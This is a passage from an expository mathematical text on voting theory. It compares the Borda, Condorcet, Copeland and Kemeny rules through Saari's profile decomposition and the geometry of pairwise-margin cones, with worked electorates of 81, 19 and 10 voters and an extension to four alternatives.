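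The three Borda walls cut the cube into six equal wedges, one for each ranking, that meet along the cyclic axis like the segments of an orange. Each wedge overlaps five of the eight majority cones. The wedge for the Borda ranking ABC contains outcomes with the majority rankings ABC, BAC and ACB and with both cycles, but none with CAB, BCA or CBA.

### How large the Condorcet part must be

Suppose the Borda ranking is ABC. The profile's Basic part can then be written as aB_A + bB_B with a > b > 0, and its Condorcet part as γC3, where γ may be positive or negative. These two parts determine the pairwise margins, which in votes are

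- A over B: 4(a − b) + 2γ
- B over C: 4b + 2γ
- A over C: 4a − 2γ

A positive γ increases A's margin over B and B's margin over C, and reduces A's margin over C. Once γ exceeds 2a, C beats A while A still beats B and B still beats C, so the ranking turns directly into a cycle.

A negative γ has a different effect, because it reduces two margins at once. A's lead over B and B's lead over C shrink together, and the smaller one disappears first. The majority ranking then exchanges those two neighbours and is still a ranking. If γ falls far enough to reverse the other lead as well, the opposite cycle appears. Call a − b the top gap and b the bottom gap. The possible results, apart from ties, are:

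| Condorcet coefficient γ | Majority result |
|---|---|
| Above 2a | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |
| Between −2 × (smaller gap) and 2a | ABC, the same as Borda |
| Between −2 × (larger gap) and −2 × (smaller gap) | BAC if the top gap is smaller, ACB if the bottom gap is smaller |
| Below −2 × (larger gap) | B beats A, A beats C, C beats B |

Saari gave these conditions in 1999 and knew of no earlier description of all the profiles on which the two rules conflict. They need a small correction at one boundary, because he counts the case γ = −2 × (larger gap) as transitive. If the larger gap is the bottom one, then at that value B beats A and A beats C, but B only ties with C, so the result is not transitive. The proof for three alternatives in *Connecting Arrow's Theorem, voting theory, and the traveling salesperson problem* treats this case correctly.

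The two gaps also determine how the two rules can disagree. If the top gap is smaller, the Borda runner-up can be the Condorcet winner. If the bottom gap is smaller, the rules can elect the same candidate but disagree about who is last. If the gaps are equal, both leads vanish at the same value of γ, so any strict majority ranking matches Borda's.

Condorcet's profile has the coefficients 68/6 for B_A, 76/6 for B_B and 19/6 for C3. Its Borda ranking is BAC, so the conditions apply after A and B exchange names, which reverses the sign of C3. The top gap is then 8/6, the bottom gap is 68/6 and γ is −19/6. Since γ lies between −136/6 and −16/6 and the top gap is the smaller one, the pairwise votes reverse Borda's order of the top two candidates.

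The original labels give the same answer directly. A's margin over B is

4(68 − 76)/6 + 2γ = 2γ − 32/6,

which is zero at γ = 16/6 and exactly one vote at γ = 19/6. With 81 voters no contest can tie, so this is the smallest Condorcet part that could make A the winner while leaving the Borda scores unchanged. A cycle would need γ above 136/6, and no electorate of 81 voters with these Borda scores can have one. C would have to beat A, which takes at least 41 votes, but C's 33 Borda points mean that she receives only 33 votes in her two contests together.

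Multiplying everything by six turns the conditions into a test that needs no coefficients. Six times a gap is a lead in Borda points, on the scale 2, 1, 0. Six times γ is the number of voters who hold ABC, BCA or CAB minus the number who hold ACB, CBA or BAC. The Borda ranking belongs to one of these two groups. If the other group is larger, call the difference between them the opposing surplus. A strict majority ranking that differs from Borda's exists exactly when this surplus is more than twice the smaller Borda lead between neighbours and less than twice the larger. Four electorates, all with the majority ranking ABC, pass the test:

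| Electorate | Borda ranking | Borda leads between neighbours | Opposing surplus | Range for a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet's 81 voters | BAC | 8 and 68 | 19 | 16 to 136 |
| The 114 voters with three winners | BAC | 12 and 18 | 30 | 24 to 36 |
| The 60 voters (20, 6, 5, 9, 14, 6) | BAC | 6 and 15 | 18 | 12 to 30 |
| 13 voters (6, 0, 6, 0, 0, 1) | ACB | 7 and 4 | 11 | 8 to 14 |

The range is widest for the 81 voters because C is so far behind that she has almost no chance of entering the contest between A and B. The example with 114 voters requires a far more exact balance. Borda's own example with twelve voters has no opposing surplus. Eight of the twelve hold rankings in the same group as the Borda ranking CBA and four do not, so the majority agrees with Borda.

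The 13 voters come from Saari's discussion of a condition due to the economist Duncan Black. If voters' preferences are *single-peaked*, which for three candidates means that some candidate is nobody's last choice, then majority voting cannot produce a cycle. Here A is nobody's last choice. A beats B by 12 to 1 and C by 7 to 6, and B beats C by 7 to 6. But the Borda scores are 19 for A, 12 for C and 8 for B. Black's condition limits the Condorcet part enough to prevent a cycle, but not enough to prevent it from reversing the order of B and C.

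### How far apart the two rankings can be

Under these conditions, a strict majority ranking can differ from the Borda ranking by at most one swap of adjacent candidates. It therefore cannot reverse the Borda ranking or put the Borda winner last. Two more general limits follow, and they hold even when some candidates tie.

A Condorcet winner's Borda score is always above average and a Condorcet loser's is always below it, so the Borda rule always ranks the Condorcet winner above the Condorcet loser. With Condorcet's 81 voters, the winner's centered score is 40 and the loser's is −96.

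The Borda ranking also limits the majority results. If those results are transitive and not a complete tie, they place the Borda winner above the Borda loser. To prove this, suppose that the Borda rule ranks A first and C last, but C beats or ties A. A's margin over C, 4a − 2γ, is then zero or negative, so γ is at least 2a and therefore positive. With a positive γ, A beats B and B beats C. Transitivity would then require A to beat C, which contradicts the assumption. The Condorcet part therefore cannot reverse A's lead over C without causing a cycle.

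The transitivity assumption is necessary. Saari gives the profile (14, 3, 11, 0, 11, 3), with 42 voters, whose Borda scores are 48 for A, 42 for B and 36 for C. A beats B by 28 to 14 and B beats C by 28 to 14, but C beats A by 22 to 20. The pairwise votes therefore form a cycle in which the Borda loser, C, defeats the Borda winner, A.

In a complete Borda tie, a and b are zero, so the margins of A over B, B over C and C over A all equal 2γ. The three contests are therefore either all ties or a cycle with equal margins, and there is no Condorcet winner.

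With three candidates, the Borda rule can overturn a pairwise majority only if that majority contains no more than two-thirds of the voters. No outcome in the representation cube has a cyclic part t above 1/3. If more than two-thirds of the voters prefer A to B, x_AB is greater than 1/3, so it stays positive after t is subtracted, and the Borda rule also ranks A above B. The same limit follows from the ballots, because each voter who prefers A to B gives A at least one more point than B, and each voter who prefers B gives B at most two more.

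Every positional rule except Borda's can elect a Condorcet loser, because the Reversal part of a profile can lift that candidate to the top. In *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules*, Doi and Nakamura (2026) asked whether rules close to Borda's are safer than the others. They say that one rule dominates another if it elects a Condorcet loser only in electorates where the other also does, and in fewer of them. The Borda rule dominates every other positional rule, but none of the others dominates another, however close it is to Borda's.

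A rule close to Borda's can elect the Condorcet loser when a more distant rule does not. Suppose 63 voters have the profile (3, 4, 27, 0, 4, 25). C loses to both A and B by 31 votes to 32, so C is the Condorcet loser. Plurality elects B, with 29 first places to C's 27 and A's 7. If a second place is worth s = 0.45 points, C wins with 30.6 points, ahead of A with 30.4 and B with 30.35, even though this rule is much closer to Borda's than plurality is. Rules closer to Borda's may still elect the Condorcet loser less often.

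Condorcet's example also generalises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fishburn proved in 1974 that for any m ≥ 3 candidates there is an electorate in which at least m − 2 of them outscore the Condorcet winner under every positional rule. With three candidates that means one rival, as in Condorcet's electorate. No more than m − 2 can do so under every positional rule, because the Borda rule is positional and never ranks a Condorcet winner last.

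### When no positional rule can elect the Condorcet winner

Positional rules differ only in their response to the Reversal part. If a profile has no Reversal part, meaning that each candidate is ranked second by the same number of voters, a Condorcet winner who loses under Borda loses under every positional rule.

Saari constructs an 18-voter example, with profile (3, 5, 0, 3, 1, 6), by setting a = 5/3, b = 4/3 and γ = −5/3 and adding three copies of the Kernel vector. B beats both A and C by 10 votes to 8, making B the Condorcet winner. Each candidate has six second places, so if a second place is worth s points, A scores 8 + 6s, B scores 7 + 6s and C scores 3 + 6s. A therefore leads B by one point for every value of s, including under antiplurality, where A and B tie in Condorcet's example.

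The same method can keep a Condorcet loser out of last place. In the 30-voter profile (5, 10, 1, 5, 0, 9), B loses to both A and C by 14 to 16. Each candidate has ten second places, while A has 15 first places, B has nine and C has six, so every positional rule ranks B second.

Condorcet's electorate has a Reversal part, so the lack of one cannot explain why A never wins there. With 1 point for a first place and s for a second, the Basic part gives B a lead of 4 over A, and the Reversal part adds 4(1 − 2s). This widens B's lead when s is below 1/2 and narrows it when s is above 1/2, cancelling it only at s = 1.

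Condorcet's claim about every positional rule therefore only just holds for these 81 voters. Adding two voters with opposite ballots, CAB and BAC, changes neither the pairwise vote margins nor B's lead of eight Borda points. But A's score becomes 31 + 41s and B's becomes 40 + 31s, so A wins under every rule with s above 0.9. Plurality also elects A if we instead add nine voters with ABC and nine with CBA, which gives A 40 first places, B 39 and C 20. Adding pairs of opposite ballots can make the Condorcet winner win under any positional rule except Borda's.

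## Nineteen voters in a cycle: Borda, Copeland and Kemeny compared

Condorcet's 81 voters have a majority ranking, so the Copeland and Kemeny rules both return it and only the Borda rule disagrees. When the majorities form a cycle, all three rules can disagree with one another. Saari and Merlin begin their study of Kemeny's rule with an electorate of 19 voters in which this happens:

| Ranking | ABC | ACB | CAB | CBA | BCA | BAC |
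|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

A beats B by 11 to 8, B beats C by 14 to 5, and C beats A by 10 to 9.

### Three outcomes from three tallies

The Borda rule adds up each candidate's votes in her two pairwise contests. B has 8 + 14 = 22, A has 11 + 9 = 20 and C has 5 + 10 = 15, so the ranking is BAC. With 1 point for a first place and s points for a second, B scores 8 + 6s, A scores 6 + 8s and C scores 5 + 5s. Every positional rule therefore gives the same ranking except antiplurality (s = 1), where A and B tie for first.

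The Copeland rule declares a three-way tie, because each candidate wins one contest and loses one.

The Kemeny rule counts, for each ranking, how many voters it contradicts on each pair:

| Ranking | A and B | B and C | C and A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 8 | 5 | 10 | 23 |
| BCA | 11 | 5 | 9 | 25 |
| BAC | 11 | 5 | 10 | 26 |
| CAB | 8 | 14 | 9 | 31 |
| ACB | 8 | 14 | 10 | 32 |
| CBA | 11 | 14 | 9 | 34 |

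ABC has the lowest total, and the Borda ranking comes third. The losing sides of the three contests have 8, 5 and 9 voters, so any set of results for the three contests contradicts at least 22 preferences, and only the cycle contradicts exactly 22. A ranking has to reverse at least one majority, and each reversal adds that majority's margin to the total. ABC reverses only C's victory over A, which adds 1. BCA reverses only A's victory over B, which adds 3, and CAB reverses only B's victory over C, which adds 9. The other three rankings reverse two majorities each. So when three candidates form a cycle, reversing the closest result gives the lowest total.

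### Three operations on one point

In the representation cube the 19 voters lie at (3/19, 9/19, 1/19), inside the cone for the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A. The coordinates sum to 13/19, so the cyclic part is 13/57 in each coordinate, and

(3, 9, 1)/19 = (−4, 14, −10)/57 + 13/57 (1, 1, 1).

The Borda rule moves the point to the nearest point on the transitivity plane, (−4, 14, −10)/57, whose signs give the ranking BAC. The distance is 13√3/57, or about 0.40, roughly three times the distance for Condorcet's electorate.

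The Copeland rule makes the same projection from a different starting point. As Saari describes it, the rule replaces each positive margin with 1 and each negative margin with −1, leaves ties at 0, and then finds the nearest point of the plane. This gives the Copeland ranking because a candidate's centered Borda score at the rounded point is her number of wins minus her number of losses. The 19 voters' point rounds to the cyclic corner (1, 1, 1), directly above the centre of the plane, so it projects to (0, 0, 0), a complete tie.

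Rounding also explains why the Copeland rule elects A from Condorcet's 81 voters and the Borda rule does not. Under the Borda rule, the path goes directly from their point to the plane and crosses the wall where A and B tie. Under the Copeland rule, the point is first rounded to (1, 1, −1), far from every wall, and the path from there stays in the cone for ABC. Rounding makes A's one-vote victory over B count as much as B's 57-vote victory over C.

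The Kemeny rule selects the nearest transitive cone and does not use the plane. Saari and Merlin measure this distance by adding up the differences between coordinates. To reach the cone for ABC, x_CA must fall from 1/19 to 0 while the other coordinates can stay the same, so the distance is 1/19. The cone for BCA is 3/19 away and the cone for BAC is 3/19 + 1/19 = 4/19 away. Multiplying these distances by 19 gives 1, 3 and 4, the numbers of contradictions that the rankings add to the minimum of 22. The same holds for any electorate, which proves the theorem that the Kemeny ranking belongs to the transitive cone at the smallest summed distance.

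Saari and Merlin picture the Kemeny rule as a solid that grows around the outcome until it touches a transitive cone. They call the solid a cube with its diagonals parallel to the axes, though with three coordinates it is an octahedron. Here it touches at (3/19, 9/19, 0), on the wall where A and C tie. The Kemeny rule makes only the smallest change that removes the cycle. The Borda rule moves the point until the A–B and B–C margins sum to the A–C margin.

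Using straight-line distance to the cones would give the same ranking here, since one reversal always breaks a cycle of three. With more candidates, the two distances can give different rankings. For example, if one repair reverses a single margin of 5 votes and another reverses two margins of 3 votes each, the Kemeny rule selects the first, because 5 is less than 6. Straight-line distance would select the second, because √18, or about 4.2, is less than 5.

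Ties can make the Copeland and Kemeny rules give different results even without a cycle. If two voters have the rankings BCA and CAB, C beats A by 2 to 0 and the other two contests are ties, so the outcome is (0, 0, 1). Rounding leaves this point unchanged, and its projection, (−1, −1, 2)/3, gives the Copeland ranking CBA. Before projection, however, the point lies on the boundaries of the cones for BCA, CBA and CAB, so all three are Kemeny rankings.

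### The nearest corner

Zwicker found that ordinary distance works for the Kemeny rule, with any number of candidates, if one measures to the corners of the cube instead of to the cones. The Kemeny ranking is the one whose corner is nearest to the outcome.

The proof needs only the expansion of a square. Let q be the outcome and R the corner of some ranking, so that each coordinate of R is 1 or −1. The squared distance between them is

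|q − R|² = |q|² + |R|² − 2 q·R,

where q·R is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The term |q|² does not depend on the ranking, and |R|² is 3 for every corner. The nearest corner is therefore the one with the largest q·R. That product adds the margins that the ranking respects and subtracts the margins that it reverses, so it is largest when the reversed margins have the smallest sum. This is also the condition for a Kemeny ranking.

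For the 19 voters, the figures are:

| Ranking | Corner | Reversed margins, in votes | 19 q·R | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | (1, 1, −1) | 1 | 11 | 1.45 |
| BCA | (−1, 1, 1) | 3 | 7 | 1.59 |
| BAC | (−1, 1, −1) | 4 | 5 | 1.65 |
| CAB | (1, −1, 1) | 9 | −5 | 1.94 |
| ACB | (1, −1, −1) | 10 | −7 | 2.00 |
| CBA | (−1, −1, 1) | 12 | −11 | 2.10 |

The cyclic corner (1, 1, 1) is closer than any of these, at 1.37. A rule that chose the nearest of all eight corners would return the majority cycle, and Zwicker shows that such a rule is majority voting in geometric form. The Kemeny rule leaves out the two corners that are not rankings.

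Zwicker's theorem also gives a reason to classify the Kemeny rule as a mean. Theorists often call it a median method because it minimises a sum of distances between rankings, as the median of a list of numbers minimises a sum of distances. A mean minimises a sum of squared distances. The corners of two rankings differ by 2 in the coordinate of every pair on which the rankings disagree, so the squared distance between the corners is four times the number of disagreements. Minimising the total number of disagreements therefore also minimises the sum of squared distances between corners, which makes the Kemeny rule a mean in the space that contains them.

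### Rules that average points

A *mean proximity rule* represents each ballot as a point in space and returns the ranking whose point is nearest to the average ballot. Lahaie and Shah, in *Neutrality and Geometry of Mean Voting*, study this family of rules, which Zwicker introduced and which includes the Kemeny rule and all the positional rules. For three candidates, the Kemeny rule places the rankings at six corners of a cube, and the Borda rule places them at the corners of a regular hexagon.

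The two figures are related because a cube seen along the line through two opposite corners has the outline of a regular hexagon. Projecting the six ranking corners onto the transitivity plane moves ABC to (2, 2, −4)/3 and BAC to (−2, 4, −2)/3, and the other four move similarly. The 19 voters' average is nearer to ABC in the cube and nearer to BAC after the projection. Flattening the cube only partly produces the rules between Borda and Kemeny that Crisman and Orrison describe, which give the Condorcet part less weight than Kemeny's rule does. The 19 voters' result changes from BAC to ABC when that weight, relative to the Basic part's, rises above 1/13.

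Copeland's rule is not a mean proximity rule, because every such rule satisfies reinforcement for rankings, which means that if two electorates have some output rankings in common, the merged electorate returns exactly those. Six voters, two each with ABC, BCA and CAB, form a balanced cycle, and the Copeland rule returns a complete tie, which leaves all six rankings open. If a seventh voter with ABC joins them, reinforcement requires ABC as the only output. But the majorities are now 5:2, 5:2 and 4:3 in the same cycle, so the Copeland rule still returns a complete tie. The Kemeny rule returns ABC, BCA and CAB for the six voters and only ABC for the seven. The Borda rule also moves from a complete tie to ABC.

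A rule can satisfy reinforcement for rankings without satisfying reinforcement for winners, and no rule that always elects the Condorcet winner satisfies the second. For example, suppose one group of 13 voters has the profile (5, 0, 4, 0, 4, 0), whose majorities cycle by margins of 5, 5 and 3, and another group of seven has the profile (0, 4, 0, 3, 0, 0). The Kemeny ranking is ABC in the first group and ACB in the second, so A comes first in both. When the groups merge, C beats both A and B by 11 to 9, and the Kemeny rule elects C. Reinforcement for rankings imposes no condition here because the two groups have different Kemeny rankings. Young and Levenglick proved in 1978 that the Kemeny rule is the only neutral rule that satisfies both reinforcement for rankings and a Condorcet condition. The main part of that condition is that the outcome never places Y directly above X when a majority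 prefers X to Y.

### Agendas in a cycle

An agenda, in which two candidates meet and the winner faces the third, elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. In a cycle, the candidate who enters last always wins, because the rival she beats wins the first vote.

Whoever sets the order of the pairwise votes can therefore choose the winner. If A meets B first, A wins by 11 to 8 and then loses to C by 9 to 10. If B meets C first, the final winner is A, and if C meets A first, it is B. C can win even though she comes last in both the Borda and Kemeny rankings. When A meets B first, C wins in four of the eight cones, namely the two in which she is the Condorcet winner and the two cyclic ones. A and B win in two cones each.

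Moving the 19 voters' point along the cyclic axis shows where each method changes its result. Their additive part has the same proportions as that of the earlier 60 voters with the profile (20, 6, 5, 9, 14, 6), so the majorities pass through the same sequence. The table gives the cyclic part t in fifty-sevenths, from one face of the representation cube to the other, and leaves out ties at the borders:

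| 57t | Majorities | Borda | Kemeny | Copeland | A against B, then C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −19 to −14 | B over A, A over C, C over B | BAC | BAC | tie | C wins |
| −14 to 4 | BAC | BAC | BAC | BAC | B wins |
| 4 to 10 | ABC | BAC | ABC | ABC | A wins |
| 10 to 19 | A over B, B over C, C over A | BAC | ABC | tie | C wins |

The 19 voters are in the last row, at 13, and the 60 voters correspond to the third row. The Borda column is constant because only the Condorcet part changes. The Copeland and agenda results depend only on who wins each pairwise contest, so they change at every wall between cones. The Kemeny ranking changes once, at the wall between two transitive cones, and stays the same when the point enters a cycle.

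### The borders inside a cyclic cone

The Kemeny rule has no jump at the entrance to a cyclic cone because it divides the cone into three equal parts and attaches each part to the transitive cone next to it. In the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A, the smallest margin decides:

| Smallest margin | Kemeny ranking |
|---|---|
| C over A | ABC |
| A over B | BCA |
| B over C | CAB |

Two parts meet where the two smallest margins are equal, and all three meet along the cyclic axis. The balanced cycle of three voters lies on this axis, so it has three Kemeny rankings. The Borda rule divides the same cone into six parts.

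The jump occurs at these inner borders, though not at the walls. Saari and Merlin illustrate it with ten voters whose profile is (4, 0, 4, 0, 2, 0). A beats B by 8 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 4, and C beats A by 6 to 4. The last two margins are equally small, so the Kemeny rule returns both ABC and CAB, each with 12 contradictions. C is last in ABC and first in CAB. The Borda ranking is ACB, with 12 points for A, 10 for C and 8 for B, and the Copeland rule ties all three candidates.

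The border is no wider in a larger electorate. With 1,000 voters in the same proportions, A beats B by 600 votes, B beats C by 200 and C beats A by 200. If one voter changes from CAB to ABC, B's margin over C rises to 202 and C's margin over A falls to 198. C's victory over A is then the smallest, so the only Kemeny ranking is ABC, with C last. If one voter instead changes from ABC to CAB, the only Kemeny ranking is CAB, with C first. Any move by one voter between the three rankings present in the electorate breaks the tie between ABC and CAB.

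Saari and Merlin consider this a violation of continuity, the principle that small changes in a profile should cause small changes in the outcome. Any rule that returns a ranking has borders where a single ballot matters, so the size of the jump is a fairer ground for complaint than the border itself. When the Borda outcome crosses a border away from a complete tie, two neighbours in the ranking change places. The Kemeny outcome here jumps between ABC and CAB, which are two swaps apart. The ranking between them, ACB, is the Borda result, but the Kemeny rule cannot return it anywhere in this cone, because ACB reverses both B's victory over C and C's victory over A when reversing one would be enough. A supporter of the Kemeny rule can answer that the near tie is real, because the voters give B over C and C over A equal support and the ranking must reverse one of them.

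### How far Borda and Kemeny can differ

Although the Borda and Kemeny rules conflict over the 19 voters, they constrain each other. Saari and Merlin proved that the Borda rule always ranks the Kemeny winner above the Kemeny loser, and that the Kemeny rule always ranks the Borda winner above the Borda loser. Le Breton and Truchon had shown only that the Kemeny winner cannot be the Borda loser and that the Borda winner cannot be the Kemeny loser.

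For three candidates, A leads B in Borda scores exactly when x_AB is greater than t, the average of the three margins. Likewise, B leads C exactly when x_BC is greater than t, and C leads A exactly when x_CA is greater than t. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and that C's victory over A is the closest. The Kemeny ranking is then ABC. Since x_CA is smaller than the other two margins, it is less than t, so the Borda rule ranks A above C.

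The converse starts from the Borda ranking. If it is ABC, then x_AB and x_BC are above average and x_CA is below, so C's victory over A is the narrowest and the Kemeny rule also returns ABC. If it is BAC, then only x_BC is above average. One of the other two margins is the smallest, so the Kemeny ranking is ABC or BCA, and B is above C in both. Renaming the candidates covers the remaining cases. The 19 voters are an example of the BAC case. Their margins are 3, 9 and 1 votes, with an average of 4⅓, so only B's victory over C is above average.

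When the majorities are transitive, the Kemeny ranking is the majority ranking, and the limits on Borda and Condorcet from the 81-voter discussion apply. So with three candidates and no ties, the Borda and Kemeny rankings are either identical or differ by a swap of two adjacent candidates. The theorem holds for any number of candidates, but with more than three it restricts only the top and bottom of the rankings.

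According to Saari and Merlin, no other positional rule has such a relationship with Kemeny's. For any other positional rule and any two rankings, some electorate has the first as its Kemeny ranking and the second as its ranking under that rule. Pairs of opposite ballots show how this happens under plurality. Adding four voters with ABC, four with CBA, three with CAB and three with BAC to the 19 gives the profile (10, 0, 8, 4, 5, 6), with 33 voters. The pairwise margins, counted in votes, don't change, so the Kemeny ranking is still ABC and the Borda ranking is still BAC. But C now has 12 first places, B has 11 and A has 10, so the plurality ranking is CBA, the reverse of the Kemeny ranking. The same method works for every positional rule except Borda's.

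The Kemeny rule's close relationship to Borda is therefore no evidence that it is the better way to settle a cycle. Saari and Merlin reject the Kemeny rule because it gives weight to the Condorcet part and so treats some ballots as if voters with cyclic preferences had cast them. Dodgson's rule, which counts the swaps needed to make a candidate the Condorcet winner, also elects A from the 19 voters, since A needs only one swap.

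### Squaring the disagreements

Kemeny's 1959 article proposed two rules. The second, which he called the mean rule, chooses the ranking with the smallest sum of squared disagreements, so a ranking that contradicts a voter on all three pairs adds 9 to the sum instead of 3. Young and Levenglick dismissed it in 1978 because it does not always respect the Condorcet winner, and later work almost entirely neglected it until *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (Lederer, Peters and Wąs, 2024) took it up again.

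Suppose three voters rank the candidates ABC and two rank them CBA. The Kemeny rule returns ABC, as it does whenever more than half the voters share a ranking. The *Squared Kemeny rule* instead minimizes the sum of squared distances to the voters' rankings. That sum is 2 × 9 = 18 for ABC and 3 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 11 for both ACB and BAC, which tie for first. Each of these two rankings agrees with the three voters on two pairs and with the two voters on one, which is as close as three pairs can come to a 60:40 split.

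Lederer and colleagues turn this behaviour into an axiom. When voters submit only two different rankings, the outcome should agree with each ranking on a share of the disputed pairs equal to that ranking's share of the votes, up to rounding. They prove that the Squared Kemeny rule is the only rule that satisfies this axiom along with neutrality, reinforcement for rankings and continuity, which here means that a large enough group can overrule any other. Young and Levenglick's theorem about the ordinary Kemeny rule has the same form, with a Condorcet condition in place of proportionality.

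Lederer and colleagues' main example is a hotel website that combines a ranking by price with a ranking by user score. For six hotels in New Haven, the two rankings disagree on ten pairs. With 70% of the weight on price, the Squared Kemeny ranking follows price on seven of these pairs and user score on three. The Kemeny rule would return the price ranking unchanged, so the 30% weight on user score would have no effect. Lederer and colleagues accept that majorities should prevail in ordinary elections. They recommend proportionality where the rankings represent criteria, or where a group such as a hiring committee wants its output to reflect everyone.

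The squared rule also protects a minority from the most extreme result. Under the Kemeny rule, 49% of the voters can get the exact reverse of their ranking if the other 51% hold that reverse ranking. Under the Squared Kemeny rule, Lederer and colleagues show that a ranking with a fraction α of the weight differs from the outcome on at most √((1 − α)/α) of all pairs. This bound is below 1 only when α is above one half, so for three candidates it does not by itself help a minority, but the actual worst case is often better. In the 60:40 example, the outcome agrees with the two CBA voters on one of the three pairs. For long lists the guarantee is stronger, and a quarter of the weight is enough to rule out the exact reverse.

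Saari's parts show how the ordinary and squared Kemeny rules differ for three candidates. The sum of squared swap distances from a ranking to the votes is 19 times the ranking's entry in the Kernel part, minus 12 times its Basic entry, minus 3 times its Condorcet entry, plus 4 times its Reversal entry. Both rules weight the Basic and Condorcet parts in the ratio 4 to 1, so they differ only in how they treat the Reversal part, which the ordinary rule does not use. If every candidate has the same number of second places, the two rules return the same rankings.

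The Kemeny and Squared Kemeny rules also agree on the 19 voters. The sum of squared disagreements is 43 for ABC, 47 for BCA and 56 for BAC. On the ten voters, ABC and CAB tie again, with 24 each, and ACB has 26, so squaring the disagreements does not remove the jump that moves C from last place to first. Squaring does break the tie in the two-voter electorate with BCA and CAB. The three Kemeny rankings there have sums of 4, 2 and 4, and the Squared Kemeny rule returns only the middle one, CBA.

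The Reversal part affects the Squared Kemeny outcome, so two electorates with the same pairwise tallies, and therefore the same point in the representation cube, can have different outcomes. The five voters above have majorities of 3 to 2 for A over B, B over C and A over C. Another five, with the profile (1, 2, 0, 0, 2, 0), have the same tallies, but ABC is the only winner, with a sum of squared distances of 10.

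## Four alternatives and more: 24 cones in six dimensions

A fourth alternative, D, raises the number of pairs from three to six, so the outcome of the pairwise votes is a point in six-dimensional space. The margins still split into an additive part, which gives the Borda ranking, and a cyclic part perpendicular to it. But the cyclic part now has several dimensions instead of one, and the regions that correspond to rankings fill a much smaller share of the space.

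### Rankings become rare

Each pattern of pairwise winners has its own cone, and n! of the cones are transitive:

| Alternatives | Pairs | Cones | Transitive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 15 | 32,768 | 720 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 21 | 2,097,152 | 5,040 | 0.24% |

Adding an nth alternative multiplies the number of rankings by n, because the new alternative can take any of n places in an existing ranking. It also adds n − 1 pairs, which multiplies the number of cones by 2 to the power n − 1. These factors are 4 and 8 for the fourth alternative and 5 and 16 for the fifth, and the gap keeps widening. The transitive share of the cones therefore falls toward zero.

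The transitive share of the cones differs from the transitive share of possible outcomes because the representation cube does not fill all cones equally. With three alternatives, the cube fills 5/6 of a unit of volume in each transitive cone and 1/6 in each cyclic cone, so transitive outcomes make up 15/16 of its volume. Saari and Merlin state that the transitive share of the volume also approaches zero rapidly as alternatives are added, so with many alternatives an outcome picked uniformly at random would almost certainly contain a cycle. Real election outcomes are not picked this way, so we can infer little from this about how often real elections have cycles.

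Consistent voters can produce all 40 non-transitive patterns for four alternatives. Saari (1985), in *The Optimal Ranking Method is the Borda Count*, proved that they can also produce every pattern that includes ties, for a total of 3⁶ = 729 combinations across the six pairs. In 24 of the 40 patterns, a cycle runs through all four alternatives. In eight, one alternative beats the other three, which form a cycle, and in the last eight, one alternative loses to the other three, which form a cycle. With four alternatives, therefore, a Condorcet winner can coexist with a majority cycle, which is impossible with three.

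### Row sums

Five voters are enough to show how the split works. Three hold the ranking ABCD and two hold BDCA. A beats each rival by 3 to 2, B beats C and D by 5 to 0, and C beats D by 3 to 2. The table gives each alternative's margins, counted in votes, against the others:

| | A | B | C | D | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | −1 | – | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| C | −1 | −5 | – | 1 | −5 |
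| D | −1 | −5 | −1 | – | −7 |

The majority ranking is ABCD. The row sums are centered Borda scores, so the Borda ranking is BACD, with 12, 9, 5 and 4 points. Three of the five voters rank A first, but A loses to B in the Borda count because the other two rank A last.

Let S_X be the row sum of X. The formula in *Connecting Arrow's Theorem, voting theory, and the traveling salesperson problem* for n alternatives makes the additive margin of X over Y

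(S_X − S_Y)/n.

The cyclic part is whatever remains of the actual margin. For the five voters, n is 4:

| Pair | Margin | Additive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | (3 − 9)/4 = −1½ | 2½ |
| A over C | 1 | (3 + 5)/4 = 2 | −1 |
| A over D | 1 | (3 + 7)/4 = 2½ | −1½ |
| B over C | 5 | (9 + 5)/4 = 3½ | 1½ |
| B over D | 5 | (9 + 7)/4 = 4 | 1 |
| C over D | 1 | (−5 + 7)/4 = ½ | ½ |

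In the additive part, B beats A by 1½ votes, but once the cyclic part is added, B loses to A by one vote. Each alternative's cyclic margins sum to zero: 2½ − 1 − 1½ for A, −2½ + 1½ + 1 for B, 1 − 1½ + ½ for C and 1½ − 1 − ½ for D.

The proof that this always works takes three steps.

1. The new margins are differences between scores, S_X/n for each alternative, so they add up. A's additive margin over C is her margin over B plus B's over C.
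2. The remainder has row sums of zero. All the row sums together total zero, because every margin appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The additive margins in X's row therefore sum to S_X, which is the sum of her actual margins.
3. A table with row sums of zero is perpendicular to every additive table. Suppose the additive table comes from scores p, and r is the remainder. Multiplying matching entries and adding over all pairs gives the sum of (p_X − p_Y) r_XY. Collecting the terms that contain p_X gives p_X times the row sum of X, which is zero.

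The additive part is therefore the orthogonal projection of the outcome, the closest additive table to the voters' margins. It ranks the alternatives by their row sums. Each Borda score is (n − 1)/2 points per voter plus half the alternative's row sum, so this ranking is the Borda ranking. B's score, for example, is 7½ + 4½ = 12. The squares of the six margins sum to 54, which equals 41 from the additive part plus 13 from the cyclic part, as Pythagoras's theorem requires.

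An additive table depends on n scores, and adding the same number to all of them does not change the table, so the transitivity plane has dimension n − 1. With four alternatives it is three-dimensional, though it is still called a plane. The cyclic part has the remaining n(n − 1)/2 − (n − 1) = (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 dimensions. That is one out of three for three alternatives, three out of six for four, and 36 out of 45 for ten.

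Cycles of length three that pass through A are enough to build the whole cyclic part. For four alternatives these are A over B over C over A, A over B over D over A, and A over C over D over A. Each contains one pair that the other two lack, so its coefficient is that pair's entry in the table. The five voters' cyclic part consists of 1½ copies of the first cycle (the B–C entry), one copy of the second (B–D) and half a copy of the third (C–D).

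### Cycles from rotated rankings

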